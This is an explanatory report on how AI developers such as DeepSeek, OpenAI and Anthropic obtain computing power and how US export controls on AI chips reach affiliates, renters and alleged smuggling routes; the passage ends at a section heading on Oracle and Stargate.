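# How AI developers obtain computing power, and how US export controls follow chips through affiliated companies

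## AI chips, computing clusters and the export control system

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised processors working together for weeks or months. The companies that build such models seldom buy all of these processors themselves, and many use machines bought by a parent company, an investor or a landlord. Since October 2022, the United States, whose firms design most of the world's advanced AI chips, has restricted which countries and companies may have them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the restrictions. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), they aim to limit Chinese companies' ability to obtain the computing power for frontier AI models, for both military and civilian purposes. The restrictions began as rules about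 shipments to named recipients, and much of the later rulemaking has been an attempt to identify who uses the chips when that is not the buyer.

### Chips and clusters

An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), built to train and run AI models in data centres. Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying large tables of numbers. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 does thousands of the individual multiplications at once, many more than an ordinary processor. Stacks of fast memory sit beside the processor so that the model's numbers can reach the arithmetic units as quickly as those units can use them.

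A cluster is many AI chips linked by a fast network so that they can work on one job. A typical H100 server links eight GPUs with a very fast internal connection, and a second network joins the servers. During training, each chip processes part of the data or part of the model, and the chips then exchange results and update the model before the next step begins. Because this exchange happens at every step, a slow connection leaves expensive chips idle, and a thousand chips at one site are far more useful for training than the same thousand scattered across ten cities. Running a finished model, called inference, is easier to spread out because a few servers can often hold a complete copy and answer users on their own. A developer who wants to train a large model therefore needs access to a large, well-connected site but does not need to own it.

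### From the designer to the developer

An AI chip such as the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, passes through many companies. Nvidia designs the H200 in California but has no factory of its own to make it. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker (a "foundry"), manufactures it in Taiwan, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). TSMC knows that its customer is Nvidia, but the order does not necessarily reveal who will eventually use the chip.

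An obscure design company is more of a concern to a foundry than Nvidia is, because it could be ordering chips for somebody else. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out procedures for foundries and chip-packaging companies. Morrison Foerster explains that when the designer is neither approved nor authorised, the foundry has to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless the manufacturing side shows otherwise.

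Most of the finished processors go to server makers, which mount them on boards and add cooling, networking and ordinary processors. A server maker knows who ordered its servers. The buyer may be a large cloud company whose plans Nvidia also knows well, or a distributor that buys in bulk and resells to smaller customers. Once a distributor has resold the servers, Nvidia may know only what the distributor chooses or has agreed to report.

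Some data centre owners buy the servers themselves, while others provide only the building, electricity and cooling, and rent space to tenants who bring their own servers. These landlords know their tenants but may not know their tenants' customers. A cloud provider owns or leases servers and rents out their use over a network, so it knows the account holder and the source of payment. The AI developer using the servers may hold that account directly or use one that a reseller or related company opened. Each seller knows its own buyer but often no one further along the chain, although the final user also matters under US law.

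An AI developer can obtain computing power in four ways. It can buy chips and run them itself. It can inherit computing power from an affiliated firm, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did from the hedge fund High-Flyer. It can receive computing power from an investor, who may provide cloud credits or build a data centre instead of paying the full investment in cash. Or it can rent computing power, by the hour or under a contract of several years. In practice these methods overlap. For example, a cloud company that invests in a developer may get much of its money back as rent. The developer's name can be expected on the invoice for the chips only if it buys them itself.

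### Measuring a chip's speed

Rules that apply only to powerful chips need a number for power. The US rules use total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so the factor of 2 counts it as two operations. Manufacturers' data sheets normally count both already, so their figure in trillions of operations per second only needs to be multiplied by the bit length. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result applies.

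The fastest version of the H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. It performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 989 × 16 = 15,824. On 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast, at about 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 gives almost the same result. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from appearing twice as powerful when it is measured on shorter numbers. Data sheets often advertise rates twice as high as these by assuming that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros, but TPP excludes this speedup.

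An H100-equivalent expresses a mixed collection of chips as the number of H100s with the same computing power. Measured by TPP, an H200 counts as one because it has the same arithmetic units as the H100. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of roughly 36,000 and counts as about 2.3. Nvidia designed the H20 to meet US export limits for China, as Becher explains in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. It has a TPP of about 2,370 and counts as 0.15. Ten thousand H20s and one thousand H200s together make about 2,500 H100-equivalents.

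The unit does not account for memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data between memory and processor. The H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100, and bandwidth can matter more than arithmetic speed when running a finished model. For that work, an H20 provides considerably more than 0.15 of an H100's performance. BIS's newest limits on sales to China therefore cap memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

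### What makes a licence necessary

The chip rules are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which also cover items such as machine tools and encryption software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* tells exporters to start from the facts of the transaction. Four of these facts can trigger a licence requirement for a chip.

The controls depend partly on the item and its destination, meaning the country where it will finally end up. BIS's Commerce Control List covers advanced AI chips under entry 3A090, which uses TPP as one of its criteria. BIS also sorts countries into groups, and the chip rules are strictest for Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. This group includes China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. The chip rules name Macau separately but treat it the same way.

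A licence requirement can also depend on the end user, wherever it is, or on the end use, such as work on a supercomputer or a weapon. The Entity List names foreign parties to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. Controls on end users and end uses can reach any product under the EAR, including products absent from the Commerce Control List, so a chip too slow for entry 3A090 may still need a licence if the customer is on the Entity List. Under BIS's guidance, a company can also be off limits as a trading partner if it does contracting, financing or freight forwarding for a weapons-proliferation project.

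Exports that require a licence can go ahead if BIS approves them, and BIS publishes the standard it uses to judge applications. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open.

These requirements continue to apply after a chip is first exported. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as sending a server from Malaysia to China. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country. It occurs when one Malaysian company sells the server to another, or when the original owner starts using it for a different purpose, even if the server never moves. The November 2026 rule on data centres relies heavily on such changes of use. According to Morrison Foerster, a new use can require a licence long after the original export, even if the current holder had no part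 in that export.

The foreign direct product rule lets the US government regulate a chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan and sells to a buyer in Singapore. Under this rule, a foreign-made item can fall under the EAR if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is a product of such technology. Nvidia's AI chips meet the test because their designs are American and advanced foundries depend on American design software and manufacturing tools. The advanced computing version of the rule applies to all destinations, and BIS kept that scope when it revised the chip rules in November 2026.

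For a long time, US export controls did not cover renting computing power. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore lawfully use the same kind of chip remotely in another country, if the chip had been lawfully exported there.

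### What counts as knowledge

Shipping a controlled chip to China without the required licence is a violation whatever the seller believed. Many end-use controls, however, apply only when the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. When chips pass through a chain of sellers who each know only their own buyer, whether these controls apply depends largely on what counts as knowledge.

The regulations define "knowledge" broadly. It includes certainty and also "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence", wording that the Bureau of Industry and Security quoted in 2004 when it proposed to change the definition. The authorities can infer such awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of facts. The 2004 proposal would have replaced "high probability" and added a reasonable-person standard, but the older wording remains the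 law. NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a legal blog at New York University, notes that US anti-bribery law uses the same concept for bribes that companies pay through agents. In both areas, a company can arrange for an intermediary to do what it would rather not know about.

Suppose a distributor receives an order for two hundred AI servers from a three-month-old firm that has no data centre and wants delivery to a freight forwarder. If the distributor asks no questions, its ignorance is a poor defence. Its position is much better if it asks, gets plausible documents and later discovers that they were forged. Many cases fall between these two, and the definition of knowledge gives a careful seller little help with them because it does not specify how high a "high" probability is or how much checking is enough. Knowledge can also create a duty after the sale, since the EAR forbid anyone to proceed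 with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur.

### Kinds of affiliate

An affiliate is a company tied to another by ownership, a common owner, a past spin-out or financing. These ties vary in strength. A parent owns all or most of its subsidiary and can normally decide what the subsidiary buys and who uses it. Sister companies have the same owner but need not own shares in each other, and that owner can let one use the other's machines without a sale. A former subsidiary has left the group but may still have largely the same managers, customers and debts.

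A minority investor formally holds too small a stake to control the company, but it may have a board seat or a contract that makes it the main supplier of computing power. A financing partner may hold no shares. It may lend the money for the chips, guarantee the lease, or set up a separate company that owns the chips and rents them to the user. In that last case, the buyer named on the invoice may have no engineers and no interest in AI.

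US export controls take account of some of these ties but not others. Under the headquarters test, a company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. A Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company therefore counts as Chinese, but may no longer count if the parent sells it. The Affiliates Rule, currently suspended, would extend restrictions to companies that are at least 50 percent owned by listed parties, but not to a listed company's parent or sister companies. Neither test considers who has lent a company money.

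### Direct sales to China

Since 15 January 2026, some chips that the US had kept out of China for three years have been eligible for sale there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X is just under the TPP limit, at about 20,900. Faster chips remain under a presumption of denial.

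Under the licence conditions, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States, and they may not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The Chinese recipient must screen its customers to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips over a network, and the applicant must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other places.

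Only exports from the United States qualify for the easier review. A chip from Taiwan must therefore enter the United States, where Reuters reports it incurs a 25 percent tariff, before going on to China. The standard of review also depends on where the chips will be used. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Shenzhen can have its application considered on the merits, but it faces a presumption of denial if the data centre is in Malaysia.

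The US approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies from December 2025 through May 2026, against requests for 3.4 million, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures reported in Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Tencent accounted for 150,000 of the approved chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military, which is separate from the Entity List.

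Far fewer chips seem to have reached Chinese data centres. Beijing has restricted imports of the H200 to reduce dependence on American technology, and in early November 2026 about 600,000 of them were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to Reuters. Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In mid-November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced a halt to these sales without giving a reason or saying whether it was permanent. Direct sales are still legal with a licence, but Nvidia, the main supplier, is making none.

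### The chip rules by date

- **7 October 2022:** BIS releases the first broad controls on advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, as the Bureau of Industry and Security recounts in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).
- **17 October 2023:** BIS tightens the controls with two rules, one on chipmaking equipment and one on chips, the latter bringing in TPP and the headquarters test.
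- **4 April 2024:** BIS publishes corrections and clarifications to both rules, which Visual Compliance's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) records.
- **2 December 2024:** BIS issues further rules on advanced computing and chipmaking and announces 140 additions to the Entity List, as the law firm Kelley Drye reports in *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*.
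- **January 2025:** The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for tiered, worldwide licensing of AI chips and for controls on certain model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).
- **16 January 2025:** BIS publishes the due-diligence rule for foundries and chip packagers.
- **April 2025:** The Trump administration halts sales of the H20 to China, a decision it reverses three months later.
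- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, after protests from industry and allied governments.
- **30 September 2025:** BIS publishes the Affiliates Rule, which it suspends that November and which, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), stays suspended until 10 January 2027.
- **8 December 2025:** President Trump announces that he will allow sales of the H200 and MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra.
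- **15 January 2026:** BIS puts that decision into effect through case-by-case review, which remains its policy on direct sales of these chips to China.
- **19 November 2026:** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) takes effect, requiring licences for chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, adding licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had never enforced.

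## DeepSeek and the hedge fund High-Flyer

DeepSeek is an AI developer in Hangzhou, China, whose models rivalled leading American ones in early 2025 at a much lower reported training cost. It began with computing power bought by High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund. Such funds choose their trades with statistical models, which need computing power, and Liang Wenfeng, who ran High-Flyer, invested far more heavily in AI chips than most. The fund bought most of these chips before the United States restricted their export in October 2022, so DeepSeek inherited a cluster that a new Chinese company could no longer have imported without a licence. DeepSeek has since needed newer chips, and how it got them is disputed.

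### The cluster High-Flyer built

Liang started buying thousands of Nvidia GPUs in 2021 as a side project while running the fund, according to the biographical article *Liang Wenfeng*. The GPUs went into Fire-Flyer 2, a cluster of 10,000 A100s, the Nvidia data-centre chip that preceded the H100. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the cluster was built in 2021 with about 1,250 servers of eight chips each, plus nearly 200 storage servers. An A100 has a little under a third of an H100's computing power, measured by total processing performance (TPP), so the cluster was equivalent to roughly 3,200 H100s.

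The engineers saved money mainly on the connections between chips. Nvidia's own A100 server, the DGX-A100, links its eight chips directly at 600 gigabytes per second and has nine network cards. High-Flyer's servers held the A100s in PCIe slots, the standard sockets for expansion cards, and shared one network card among all eight. Each chip multiplied matrices at about 83 percent of the DGX version's speed. A High-Flyer server cost 60 percent as much as a DGX-A100 and drew 2,500 watts instead of 4,200.

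The network saved even more. Fire-Flyer 2 needed 122 switches, the devices that route traffic between servers, while a DGX cluster of the same size would have needed 1,320. Its designers split the cluster into two zones of about 600 GPU servers each, with fast connections inside each zone and only a few links between them. The storage servers connect to both zones, so every GPU server can read the same data. Scheduling software lets at most one job at a time run across both zones, and only one pair of servers in that job exchanges data between the zones. An and colleagues put the price of the whole cluster at 11,600 and that of the DGX equivalent at 23,000, in relative units rather than yuan or dollars.

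A program called HFReduce made up for some of the lost speed by adding up the GPUs' results on each server's ordinary processors while the GPUs kept computing. The cheap connections also suited the popular models of 2021, which often had fewer than a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and did not need much memory. When large language models arrived, the engineers added direct links between pairs of GPUs.

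In May 2023 Liang announced that High-Flyer would pursue artificial general intelligence, and launched DeepSeek. He told the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr that month that the fund had acquired its 10,000 A100s before the US restrictions. According to GZERO Media, High-Flyer set DeepSeek up as an independent company, but Liang effectively controlled it through the fund. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) describes High-Flyer as DeepSeek's owner. The companies' machines are also hard to separate. The Fire-Flyer paper lists Liang and his coauthors under DeepSeek and describes the cluster as theirs, although it is two years older than the company. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis says High-Flyer and DeepSeek share a pool of GPUs, which they use for both trading and AI training.

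### Why the older chips needed no licence

The October 2022 controls covered the A100 but did not apply to sales that Nvidia and its distributors had already completed. DeepSeek started using the cluster in 2023 without any new export for a seller to declare. US export records would have listed a hedge fund's purchases from 2021, but no AI developer.

The chips remained under US jurisdiction, however. If High-Flyer had sold the servers to DeepSeek after October 2022, BIS could have argued that the sale was an in-country transfer and needed a licence. Running DeepSeek's jobs on servers that High-Flyer kept is closer to renting out computing time, which BIS then treated as outside its rules. Either arrangement would have been between two Chinese companies under the same control, and BIS would have had little chance of learning about it unless one of them disclosed it.

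High-Flyer and DeepSeek could also buy newer chips lawfully for about a year after the first controls. The 2022 rule covered only chips with both high computing speed and very fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800 for the Chinese market, which SemiAnalysis describes as equal to the H100 in computing power but with lower network bandwidth. BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by basing the limit on TPP, which does not depend on a chip's links. DeepSeek trained its best-known models on H800s. But *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes Liang as saying in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

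### What DeepSeek-V3 cost to train

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, the model it used to build R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous a month later. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides the training into three stages and measures each in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour). Pre-training, in which the model learns from a large body of text, took nearly all the GPU-hours. The second stage taught the model to handle longer texts, and the third, post-training, refined its answers. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s and assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

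| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Days on 2,048 chips | Cost at 2 dollars an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | 54.2 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | 2.4 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | 0.1 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | 56.7 | $5.576 million |

R1 added little to this. DeepSeek reported in a September 2025 *Nature* paper that the further training that turned V3 into R1 took about 147,000 GPU-hours on H800s, or $294,000 at the same rate. It also disclosed using A100s with a smaller model to prepare the experiments.

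The 5.6 million dollars that many readers took for the cost of developing V3 is a notional rent for eight weeks of successful training on chips that DeepSeek already had. As heise online's *DeepSeek* points out, the company warns in its own report that the figure leaves out earlier research and "ablation experiments", in which researchers remove or change one part of a model to find out how much it contributes. The figure also leaves out failed runs, salaries and the purchase of the cluster.

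The cost of some of these omissions can be roughly estimated. An and colleagues remark that renting cloud computing for about two years can cost as much as buying a dedicated cluster. Renting 2,048 chips for two years at 2 dollars per chip per hour would cost about 72 million dollars, thirteen times the published figure. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that the final run may account for a fifth or less of the computing that goes into a large model. If that held for V3, all the computing behind it would have cost at least 28 million dollars at DeepSeek's assumed rental rate.

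DeepSeek's reported figure of 2.8 million GPU-hours for V3 is credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas for training compute to V3 and estimates about 2.5 million. The estimate depends on the model's size and the amount of training text. Anyone can confirm the size from the published weights, but only DeepSeek can confirm the amount of text.

V3 also looks less unusual beside other models given its design. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, eleven times as many as V3. V3 is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which sends each piece of text through only a small part of the network. It uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters, also eleven times as many, and the two developers trained on similar amounts of text.

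### Estimates of the total stock

In early 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, far more than the 2,048 chips used in the training run, and had ordered many more H20s. heise online gives the total as about 60,000 chips, including the 10,000 A100s. Subtracting the other three types leaves about 30,000 H20s. SemiAnalysis put spending on servers at about 1.6 billion dollars and the cost of operating them at 944 million. These sums are consistent with the 5.6 million dollars for V3, because they cover all the servers that DeepSeek and High-Flyer use for many purposes.

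In July 2026, minutes of a meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang, and investors circulated in China. Zhang writes in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that, according to the minutes, Liang put the company's computing resources at the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series GPUs, most of them delivered in the previous two months. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes, and Fan and Li write that Bloomberg had not verified the transcript.

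Converting the chips to H100-equivalents by TPP makes the figures easier to compare. The conversion treats the "H-series GPUs" in the minutes as H100s.

| Estimate | Chips | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-Flyer's and DeepSeek's own disclosures, 2023–2024 | 10,000 A100s and 2,048 H800s | about 5,200 | An interview and two technical papers |
| SemiAnalysis, early 2025 | 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s, about 30,000 H20s | about 28,000 | The firm's own model of the chip supply chain |
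| Minutes attributed to Liang, July 2026 | Not itemised | about 20,000 | Unconfirmed minutes that the news outlet Yicai saw |

The figure in the first row is a minimum, since DeepSeek had no reason to list chips that it did not use for the work in question. The other two figures are hard to reconcile. If most of the 20,000 arrived in the two months before July 2026, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents that spring, about a third of what SemiAnalysis had estimated more than a year earlier. Part of the gap may exist because SemiAnalysis counted chips that DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer, and because many of the H20s were still on order a few months before the United States halted their sale. Liang was asking investors for money to buy computing power, which gave him a reason to stress how little the company had. He also had a reason to leave out any chips that had reached it illegally.

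The 10,000 H100s are the most consequential item in SemiAnalysis's estimate because the H100, unlike the H800, has needed a licence for China since October 2022. If DeepSeek had access to that many, the chips had either entered China unlawfully or were in another country, where a Chinese company could lawfully use them over a network. SemiAnalysis refers readers to its paid subscription product, the Accelerator Model, for details, so other researchers cannot easily check the number.

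The investor meeting was part of a change in how DeepSeek pays for its chips. The company relied on High-Flyer for funding until 2026, when it raised about 7 billion dollars in its first outside round. According to Zhang, Liang contributed 20 billion of the more than 50 billion yuan raised in that round, and the other investors included Tencent, the battery maker CATL and a Chinese state fund for AI. Fan and Li report that DeepSeek then held talks to raise at least 10 billion yuan more for an expansion that includes computing capacity. It suspended the talks in July, partly because Liang was frustrated by the reports of his comments.

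### The smuggling allegations

The most serious accusations concern Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the successors to its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. US rules bar Blackwell chips from China. In December 2025 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand of them. Six people with knowledge of the matter told the outlet that smugglers had sent servers to data centres in countries allowed to buy them, dismantled them there and brought the parts into China.

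Other outlets relayed further details of the alleged scheme. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) reports that companies that develop server equipment inspected the installations before the smugglers took them apart. DIGITIMES (2025) writes that shell companies in Southeast Asia bought the servers and that the GPUs crossed borders in suitcases. If these accounts are right, the seller's inspectors visited a working data centre that belonged to the buyer on the invoice, and they could not have learned from a single visit where the chips would be a month later.

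Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it had seen no evidence of "phantom datacenters" built to deceive it and its partners, and had received no tips about them. It called such smuggling "far-fetched" but said it pursued every tip. DIGITIMES reported that DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment.

Two months later, in Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of the American chips before releasing the model. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond. The official would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, so it is unclear whether the claim rested on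 new evidence or on the same information that The Information's sources had.

In January 2026, Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical assistance, citing documents his committee had obtained from Nvidia. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) quotes the documents as describing "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware" for the H800. Moolenaar also wrote that the Chinese military later used DeepSeek's models, according to Nellis's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (2026). Nvidia replied, in a statement to 3DTested, that it would be "nonsensical" for China's military to depend on American technology. The documents are firmer evidence than anonymous sources, but they concern a chip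 that Nvidia designed for China and could lawfully sell there until October 2023.

DeepSeek is one of several Chinese companies under suspicion. By June 2026, US officials feared that Chinese firms had bought Nvidia Blackwells through overseas subsidiaries (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, but this is a national total and does not show how many DeepSeek has.

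### Which chips trained V4

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models, the smaller V4-Flash and the larger V4-Pro, on 24 April 2026. Unlike with V3, it did not clearly describe the hardware used for their main training. In November, Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit research group led by a former OpenAI researcher, published evidence from the models themselves.

Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* relies on the random numbers that fill a model before training. Software generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed. A GPU produces many of them in parallel, and their arrangement depends on how many processor cores the chip has. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the original ones. The group tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and arrangement, looking for those that reproduced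 the traces.

V3 matched Hopper, consistent with DeepSeek's own disclosure. V4-Flash matched Nvidia's B200 or B300, which have 148 cores, and V4-Pro matched the GB200 or GB300, which have 152. All four are Blackwell chips. With so many combinations, chance alone should produce a best match of about 8 sigma, a measure of distance from ordinary random variation. The strongest evidence for each of the six Chinese models that matched Blackwell ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had named it. For V4-Flash, the group reproduced the match on physical Blackwell chips and ruled out specially configured AMD hardware, the only alternative it had identified. It considers AMD very unlikely for V4-Pro.

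The group also estimated how many chips each training run needed from the model's size and the amount of training text. Its best estimate is 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwells for V4-Flash and 2,000 to 2,500 for V4-Pro, although the wider range for V4-Pro is 750 to 6,000. The same calculation for V3 gives 2,000 to 2,500 Hopper chips, which includes the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. The several thousand Blackwells reported by The Information would have been enough for both V4 models.

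This is strong evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwell chips. However, the fingerprint identifies only the hardware on which somebody created the starting numbers, and DeepSeek could have moved to other chips afterwards. As Owen (2026) stresses in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, it also does not show who owned the chips or where the training happened, since a Blackwell leaves the same trace in Malaysia as in Inner Mongolia.

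Blackwells in Inner Mongolia would mean that somebody had broken US export law, but renting them in a third country could have been lawful in April 2026, before BIS's rule on remote access. The claim that they are in China still depends on The Information's six sources and one unnamed official. The smuggling account also fits V4-Flash better than V4-Pro. According to Tom's Hardware, smugglers and their customers prefer servers with eight B200s, which are easier to hide than the 72-chip racks in which Nvidia mainly sells the GB200. DeepSeek may therefore have got access to V4-Pro's chips another way, possibly by renting them abroad.

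DeepSeek also uses chips from the Chinese company Huawei for V4, though probably not for its pre-training. It optimised V4 for Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips, and Reuters reported that it had used them for some of the training, according to Cunningham. The leaked transcript mentions an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which Liang reportedly equated to 4,000 Nvidia B-series GPUs. That would be roughly 9,000 H100-equivalents by TPP, nearly half of the 20,000 in the minutes if that total includes the Huawei chips. Cunningham concludes that this many chips could plausibly serve DeepSeek's users and do much of its post-training, but finds nothing that establishes that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on them.

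*Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reports that the Shenzhen government announced the work in June 2026. The team used a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to the announcement. Post-training is further work on a model that has already been trained. Chinese chipmakers have succeeded with inference but still struggle with the much more complex process of training, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026).

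Liang told investors that using more domestic chips for training was a major priority for DeepSeek, and that he expected Huawei to begin delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. DeepSeek and Huawei are also designing future chips together, two people told The Information for *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*. Cunningham estimates that replacing one Nvidia GB300 would take three to five Huawei chips for running a finished model, and eight to ten for training a large new one.

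## OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI: computing power from investors, cloud providers and sister companies

OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which develops Claude, rent nearly all of their computing power, some of it from their own shareholders. Anthropic's competitor xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, built its own data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which rents part of the Memphis capacity to Anthropic.

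AIStockWire, a financial newsletter, puts OpenAI's signed computing contracts at $730.4 billion and Anthropic's at $671.5 billion (*OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion*, 2026). Both totals count some contracts at their maximum value, which they may never reach. Anthropic had to publish the main terms of its computing contracts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI has made no such filing, so the details of its contracts come from suppliers' filings and company announcements.

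The table shows the largest contracts. The minimums for Anthropic come from its amended prospectus, as Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The dates and most of the exit terms come from Zinner (2026), *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Amazon's figure for OpenAI is AIStockWire's total for Amazon minus Anthropic's share.

| Developer | Supplier | Amount | How the contract can end early |
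|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Oracle | about $300 billion | No terms disclosed |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion | No terms disclosed |
| OpenAI | Amazon | about $138 billion | No terms disclosed |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave and Cerebras | $42.4 billion | OpenAI can cancel part |
| Anthropic | Google | at least $121.3 billion, to 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
| Anthropic | Amazon | at least $110.0 billion, to 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
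| Anthropic | Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion, to 2033 | The same, and Anthropic can cancel capacity that never arrives |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

### Microsoft's investment in OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. By 2023 it had committed about $13 billion in all. OpenAI trained its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and much of the investment came back to Microsoft as payment for computing time.

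Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of new shares in a developer, and the developer spends $8 billion of that on the company's cloud. The cloud company records $8 billion of revenue. If the service costs $5 billion to run, the cloud company has spent $7 billion overall and holds shares that it bought for $10 billion. The developer has sold part of its equity to get computing power that its sales could not have paid for. If the cloud company provides cloud credits instead of cash, the result is similar, but the $8 billion never leaves its accounts.

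OpenAI eventually needed more chips than Microsoft was willing to supply. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive position in return for a right of first refusal on new capacity, and in October 2025 it gave up that right too. The October agreement also restructured OpenAI, gave Microsoft a stake of about 27 percent, and committed OpenAI to buy $250 billion of Azure services. That purchase is about nineteen times what Microsoft had agreed to invest, so most of the money has to come from OpenAI's customers or other investors.

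### Oracle and the Stargate venture

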